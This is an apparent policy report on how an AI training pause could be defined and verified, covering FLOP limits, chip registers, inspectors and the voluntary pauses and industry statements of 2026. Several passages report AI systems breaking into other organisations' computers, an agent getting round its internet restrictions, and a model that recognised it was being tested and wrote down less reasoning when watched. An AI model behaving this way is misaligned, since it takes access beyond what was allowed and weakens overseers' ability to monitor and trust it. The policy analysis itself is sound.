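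Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected President Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion. This seems too confident, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have wanted more than disarmament.

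Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover what its political chief called the "bareness of the cupboard". This was partly because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it learned how weak Britain was. Inspection can therefore do harm even if nobody uses the information to plan an attack.

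The theory explains less about the American refusal to join the test pause in 1986. Seismic stations could have checked for explosions without exposing much else, but Washington wanted to keep testing. The conflict between transparency and security matters most when both sides want to stop.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. For the INF Treaty, the Americans proposed continuous inspection at only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

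Another possibility is an outside body that reports only whether each state is complying. Both sides must trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out, but the United States made such trust harder to establish when it used inspectors in Iraq for spying.

A wider ban can also make intrusive checks unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have monitored a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on military ones, because inspectors would not have had to tell them apart. But no government would have given up its civilian lorries and buses to make monitoring easier. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so the choice between a wide ban and a narrow one arises often. A narrow pause restricts civilians less, but it is harder to verify without looking closely at civilian activity.

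## What would an AI training pause halt, and could it be checked?

The choice between a wide ban and a narrow one is especially hard for a pause on AI training, because the chips that train a new model can also run existing models for paying customers. A company builds a model in stages. In the first training run, tens of thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The company can then use the model internally, including for research on its successor, and release it to the public.

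A pause could cover any of these activities, and the choice decides who pays for it.

| What stops | What can continue | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Large first training runs | Refining and selling existing models | Companies about to start a run, and builders of new data centres |
| Reinforcement learning | First runs, and sales of finished models | Companies with a strong but unfinished model, and small firms that refine other companies' models |
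| AI-run research | Research by people, and sales | Companies whose models already do much of their research |
| Internal use | Sales to the public | The developer's own staff, including safety researchers |
| Public release | Training and research in private | Customers, and companies that need the income |

A ban on public release would be the easiest to check, since customers would notice a new model. But it would cut companies' income while letting them build stronger models in private. A training pause would largely do the opposite, stopping the training of stronger models while letting companies keep earning money from existing ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training.

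Companies that pause voluntarily can choose a much narrower scope. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release but continued smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

A pause on first training runs alone would also fail to stop the methods behind much of the recent progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that companies have turned to methods that let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as stop training, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains.

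AI Futures Project also has a proposal aimed at AI-run research, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect on a company that barely automates its research. It might also win over people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because the rule will hardly matter if they are right. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want companies to move resources away from only the riskiest research, and only after AI-run research passes an agreed danger threshold. They are unsure whether even this would do more good than harm.

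### Limits set in FLOP

Governments would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Most proposals therefore limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP. The length of a run is then a matter of division:

seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

A training run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, gives a similar estimate of four to six months on more than 100,000 chips for training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026.

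| Chips | With today's methods | With methods six times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 24 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 40 years | Over 6 years |

The right-hand column shows the main weakness of any fixed limit. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, a company could get the same result from about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁶ would no longer stop it.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a sixfold reduction takes about 20 months. The estimate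 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, whose range was a halving every 5 to 14 months, so a sixfold reduction could take anywhere from 13 months to three years. Their data ended in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important and before AI did much AI research, so the current rate could be outside that range. Progress is also uneven, and Ho's group credited one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving.

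Hidden chips threaten a one-year pause less than a halt lasting decades, which would leave time to finish a secret training run. Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips on the first day and wants to match the run in the example. If it starts at once, it needs four years. It does better to wait for more efficient methods. If efficiency triples each year, its best plan is to start after about 16 months and finish after 27. Even at the fastest rate in Ho's range, it would finish after about 21 months. To finish within the year, it would need some 35,000 to 40,000 hidden chips, or about 15,000 if the chips were two and a half times as fast, as Scher and colleagues assume. A sudden invention like the transformer could let 10,000 chips finish the run within the year, but steady progress would not.

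### Where draft treaties put the limit

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. There is still no consensus on how high the cap should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals and found that only four specified a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The run in the example would be legal under the highest cap but is 500 times larger than the lowest allows.

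MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest limit. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for refining existing models, because by mid-2025 at least 50 models had exceeded the main limit and anyone could download many of them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

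Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a registered building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A sixfold gain in efficiency would let them match that result in four months, so the draft would also ban most research into better training methods and better AI chips.

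This goes much further than a moratorium. It would cut training to well below existing levels and last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and describe stages that could lead up to such an agreement, starting with joint declarations. A version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder and its president. It advises against smaller first steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

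In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Several of the researchers wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that how long the pause could last depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

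### Five ways to check

| Check | What it detects | How fast | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Undeclared or missing chips | Months | No international register |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Days or weeks | Satellites work now, but foreign power records need cooperation |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips on a site, and false accounts of their use | Hours to days, once inspectors have access | No international inspectors |
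| Reports from chips or networks | Training disguised as permitted use | Almost at once, if the devices are secure | Not yet secure against governments |
| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Unpredictable | Some legal protection, but none tied to a pause |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chip register in which owners would tell a central regulator what chips they have and where they are, and update the entry after each sale. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to submit the first list and would then update it at least every 90 days. A third of a one-year pause could therefore pass before the register was complete, and slow detection makes cheating more tempting.

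New chips are fairly easy to register. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the memory they need. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges tracking this production considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, though they are probably scattered.

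In 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion measure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking exports would help against smuggling but would give China no information about chips in the United States.

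Satellites can find large unregistered sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold depends on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a country deliberately concealed them. That range includes the roughly 40,000 chips that could defeat a one-year pause.

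Power records alone can't confirm that a site is an AI data centre, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Someone still has to visit. Neither power records nor a visit can reliably show whether a known data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would do most of the checking. In MIRI's plan they would have continuous access to the chips, check the operators' records and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Such close supervision has a precedent in the United States, where regulators station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Foreign inspectors in an AI data centre might see trade secrets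 or military work, so MIRI would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on instruments.

Devices on the chips or the network could reduce the need for visitors. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables between them would hinder it. Scher and colleagues thought that chip-based monitoring able to resist a capable government was two to five years away, although weaker versions might take only months. One difficulty is that a cheat could disguise training as ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives three possible remedies:

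- proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- recomputing enough of the output to leave almost no room for hidden messages

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Chips that can only run approved models would avoid the problem, but factories would need time to produce them, and governments would have to monitor the old chips in the meantime. Fithian told Nautilus that the monitoring tools were still in development. He was reassured that a violation would have to be large, since nobody could easily pretend for months that 100,000 busy chips were doing something else.

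Whistleblowers can reveal a secret data centre that instruments miss, because it still needs engineers, electricians and suppliers. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to check how American companies divide their computing power, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. An engineer on a secret government project would have much more to fear, especially in China, and a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

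If a one-year pause started soon, it could at first be checked only with satellites, sales records and whistleblowers. Resident inspectors could be added quickly if both governments agreed. Secure chips would probably not be ready in time.

### Missiles, explosions and data centres

Learning what the chips in a large data centre are doing is harder than finding the data centre, just as counting the warheads on a missile is harder than finding its silo.

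INF Treaty inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage, by measuring neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with AI models, whose weights and code give no outward sign of how they will behave. This is a serious problem for a treaty on what military models may do, but much less of a problem for a training pause, because inspectors would only need to establish how the chips were being used.

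An AI training run is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. The shock from an underground explosion reaches instruments in other countries within minutes, whereas a training run sends no such signal across a border. But a frontier training run lasts for months, so inspectors have much longer to notice it.

Even with seismic signals to help detect nuclear tests, Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of inspections. By early 1963, Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow would accept three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* treats both figures as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. An AI pause could exempt small training runs, much as the 1963 treaty exempted underground tests. But the effects of a one-kiloton explosion stay the same, while better methods make a training run of a given size more powerful every year. The exemption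 would therefore have to shrink during the pause, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

*Proving the Negative* raises the same concern as Coe and Vaynman, that monitoring exposes secrets. It examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not have to stop them. This would reduce surprise, but a government that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

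### A jump when the pause ends

Chips and ideas could accumulate while training stops, so the first models trained afterwards might be far more capable than any before them. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, raises the hardware part of this objection, saying that computing power will keep getting cheaper whether or not companies pause.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, on top of the threefold annual gain in efficiency. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, the next big run could be equivalent to roughly 12 to 15 times the computation of the last one before the pause. On these assumptions, the industry would have reached about the same level by then without a pause. But the pause would remove the models in between, so companies and regulators could not learn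 from those models' failures before facing a much stronger one. AI could overshoot its earlier trend if companies spent a year's savings on one enormous run.

Limits on chip production are one answer. MIRI's draft would allow little more than the replacement of ageing chips, and the plan for chips that cannot train AI models would gradually remove those that can. Both suit a long halt better than a short one, because after a single year most of the chips that companies owned on the first day would still be in their data centres, ready to use.

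Research is harder to halt than training. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient and check the ban through interviews, auditors and records of where researchers work. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But power records can't reveal an idea that a researcher works out on paper, and a government might find it hard to justify such intrusive checks for a twelve-month pause. AI Futures Project admits that under its own proposal, without a research ban, companies could also stockpile training data for later use.

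The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether AI systems may keep doing research during it. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model helps build the next one faster, so a pause that starts when models are more capable leaves less time to react if someone breaks it. The same reasoning suggests a bigger jump in capability when the pause ends, unless it covers AI-run research as well as training.

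The expiry rule could also limit the jump. AI Futures Project sees a full pause as a stopgap, to be followed by rules on how companies divide their computing power. In its example, 70 per cent would go to outside customers, 25 per cent to safety research and 5 per cent to making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could use only 5,000 of them to train a new model. The 145-day run would take almost eight years, or about two years and eight months if methods had become three times more efficient during the pause. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from using it to make models more capable, since their competitors would benefit too.

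## Have AI companies paused, and which parts of a pause do they support?

AI companies stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026, but no two of them have ever agreed to pause training together. The best-known request for a joint pause came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

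More than 1,100 people signed the letter within a week, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered it. The request was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep selling existing systems and not all research had to stop. But the threshold was vague, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, and a rival would have struggled to tell in advance whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories also did not say who would check compliance, and they insisted that all key actors take part, which let any one of them block the pause.

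OpenAI had already endorsed part of the idea, writing that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used to create new models. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and added, "That point is now." Because OpenAI had not named a date, it could agree with the principle and continue development.

No pause followed, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody would have known what to do with the extra months, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. That is a reasonable point about experiments on models, but the signatories mainly wanted companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared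 safety rules, which did not require better models. More than three years later, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were both still asking for common standards.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Over 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to proceed and the public strongly supported doing so. These conditions might never be met, so the ban is not a time-limited moratorium. The statement also required less of AI companies at first than the 2023 letter did, because each company could say that the model it was training was not yet superintelligent.

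### Promises with conditions

The companies' own rules have become more conditional. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring extra safeguards when models reach set levels of capability and risk. Anthropic used to promise in the policy to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

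OpenAI's condition also depends on its rivals. In 2025 it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI said it would announce any relaxation. This reciprocity works in one direction only, because the clause does not require OpenAI to tighten its rules if a rival is careful.

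Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The prediction is reasonable, but a sincere company would make the same conditional promise in a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if everyone else cooperates.

Other promises depend on what the company itself believes. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thought AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". According to the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that anyone who thought money would keep OpenAI from stopping did not understand the company. Neither man explained how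 an outsider could tell that his condition had been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked Amodei to be more precise and say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it.

### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work. The table gives the main cases.

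| Company | When | Length | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger defences |
| OpenAI | August | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tighter security and more safety tests |
| OpenAI | Late September | No end date | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
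| Anthropic | November | At least six weeks | The first training run of its next model | Satisfaction with security and alignment in January |

Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks in the summer. None of these was a mutual pause, since each company acted alone. OpenAI paused after safety failures, and its September pause followed an incident in which an agent got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. By contrast, Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

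According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI ended its August pause and released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told it that they could not say whether the model was safe. The testers had found that the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. When OpenAI paused again in September, it also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions. By early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the work within about two months.

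On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of the announcement. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security teams, and over 100 more employees are following, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic also trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters of chips, to make the models harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the lost time. He said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

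Six weeks is a considerable delay if rivals are only a few months behind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

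The doubts are mostly about whether the pause is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the new one. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished a training run and would spend the six weeks on later stages of the same models, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would speak out if the pause were a sham. Better evidence is that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would expose it to lawsuits. So the delay is probably real, but only Anthropic can confirm how long it is.

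The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause. The delay hardly interrupted sales, because Anthropic released new versions of its two top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was holding back some newer models from general release. An earlier hold lasted longer, with Mythos kept back from February to June, and Amodei said in October that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

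### Fourteen days before the next generation

Anthropic also adopted a new waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose each model takes six months to build and developers need its help from the first day of work on its successor. A 14-day wait before they could use it would lengthen each generation by about 8 per cent, and a 90-day wait by almost half. If AI research speeds up until a generation takes three months, the same waits would add about 15 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. A fixed waiting period is therefore attractive because it slows development by a larger proportion as progress accelerates, whereas a limit set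 in FLOP becomes weaker as training methods improve.

In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. They would lose more under AI Futures Project's nine-month proposal, which is nearly twenty times as long as Anthropic's wait. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

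### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request was that Washington back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the first to sign. Fortune (2026) also names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao.

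OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change speed now. A company could therefore support the statement without delaying any models. Signing may have been riskier for some individuals. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously.

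The signatories of the July statement, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Pachocki went further in September, when he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He was therefore recommending that companies slow down before any agreement, despite the pressure that the signatories had given as the reason they would not.

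### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September borrowed the statement's title but asked for more, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He believed that slowing down enough to gain one or two years for alignment research would greatly reduce the danger, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

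His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

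Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly noted that neither man had endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported embedded evaluators, provided a few bodies did not control the oversight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

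| Request | In favour | Reservations or refusals | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for slowing AI | OpenAI, Anthropic and over 1,200 employees | | OpenAI has proposed one measure |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, Altman, Nadella | Nadella wants wider control of the oversight | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some, with less access than employees have |
| Common safety standards | Amodei, Altman, Pachocki | Hassabis wants more work on the details of the whole plan | A voluntary accord on controls and auditors |
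| Joint limits on the pace of progress | Amodei, Pachocki | Musk doubts that research will slow, and Zuckerberg sees no need | None |
| Coordination with rival governments | Amodei, Altman, Pachocki | Amodei would keep chip exports to China restricted | A US-Chinese hotline for AI incidents |
| A complete halt to training | None of these leaders | Amodei and Altman reject it | None |

Companies have made the most progress on giving outside evaluators access. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it found that development had sped up, which was unflattering for a company calling for a slowdown. But evaluators have not received everything an employee can see. Mowshowitz argues that full access is expensive and annoying even for well-meaning companies, because they have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle to inspections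 between governments.

### The White House accord and the proposals of November

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Amodei has welcomed it as support for something like embedded evaluators, but its main terms do not limit how fast anyone trains models. The lack of such a limit helps explain why the accord attracted Meta, whose chief executive saw no need for a slowdown, and Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

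Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much more worried in an essay of 22 November. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint, and thought the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Wang accepted Amodei's diagnosis, but the newspaper's account includes no commitment to slow down that other companies could match.

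Pachocki made a more concrete proposal the same day. He wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first training run. OpenAI uses the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and n is the number of pieces. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

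Developers would promise not to cross a shared limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better method than reading a model's written reasoning. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as wanting "a first limit on development" and a concrete statement of what companies must achieve before they go beyond it. The pause would have an unusually clear expiry rule, because it would end when the safety work was done, whatever the date.

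Unlike a limit in FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as training became more efficient. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a much better measure than computation. But later reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, so the limit would miss much recent progress. Companies also train on different data and split text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer that had agreed to his proposal.

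A week later, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. In his new essay, Amodei called on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. The two companies now broadly agree that development should stop at some threshold, but OpenAI has proposed a measure for an industry standard, while Anthropic has proposed a law.

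### Would an agreement be legal?

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to train less has made no agreement, so Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses do not raise a problem under the Act. Courts also protect companies' joint requests to the government. But an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to postpone their next models by six months could raise a problem, because competitors would be arranging for customers to wait longer for better products.

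A good motive might not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Publicly inviting a rival to cooperate can also lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal to its only rival that they should end their price war. A unilateral pause that openly invites rivals to join looks somewhat similar.

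But both cases concerned prices, and competitors often write safety standards together without breaking the law. Nobody can be sure how a court would treat a joint pause on training. Altman said in September that the companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, although international coordination would need the US government's help. He and Amodei may both be right, because they were probably thinking of different measures. Companies need no exemption to host embedded evaluators or to write a safety case, as OpenAI says it now does before training runs that it expects to greatly increase capability. A shared limit such as Pachocki's carries much more legal risk. Congress could remove the doubt by imposing the limit itself or by granting an exemption, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

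David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, wrote that companies that really wanted to slow down should do so without asking permission, and that demanding rules that let them coordinate could look like extortion. He is right that the law leaves each company free to slow down alone, but doing so doesn't stop its rivals from continuing.

### Low cost or no alternative?

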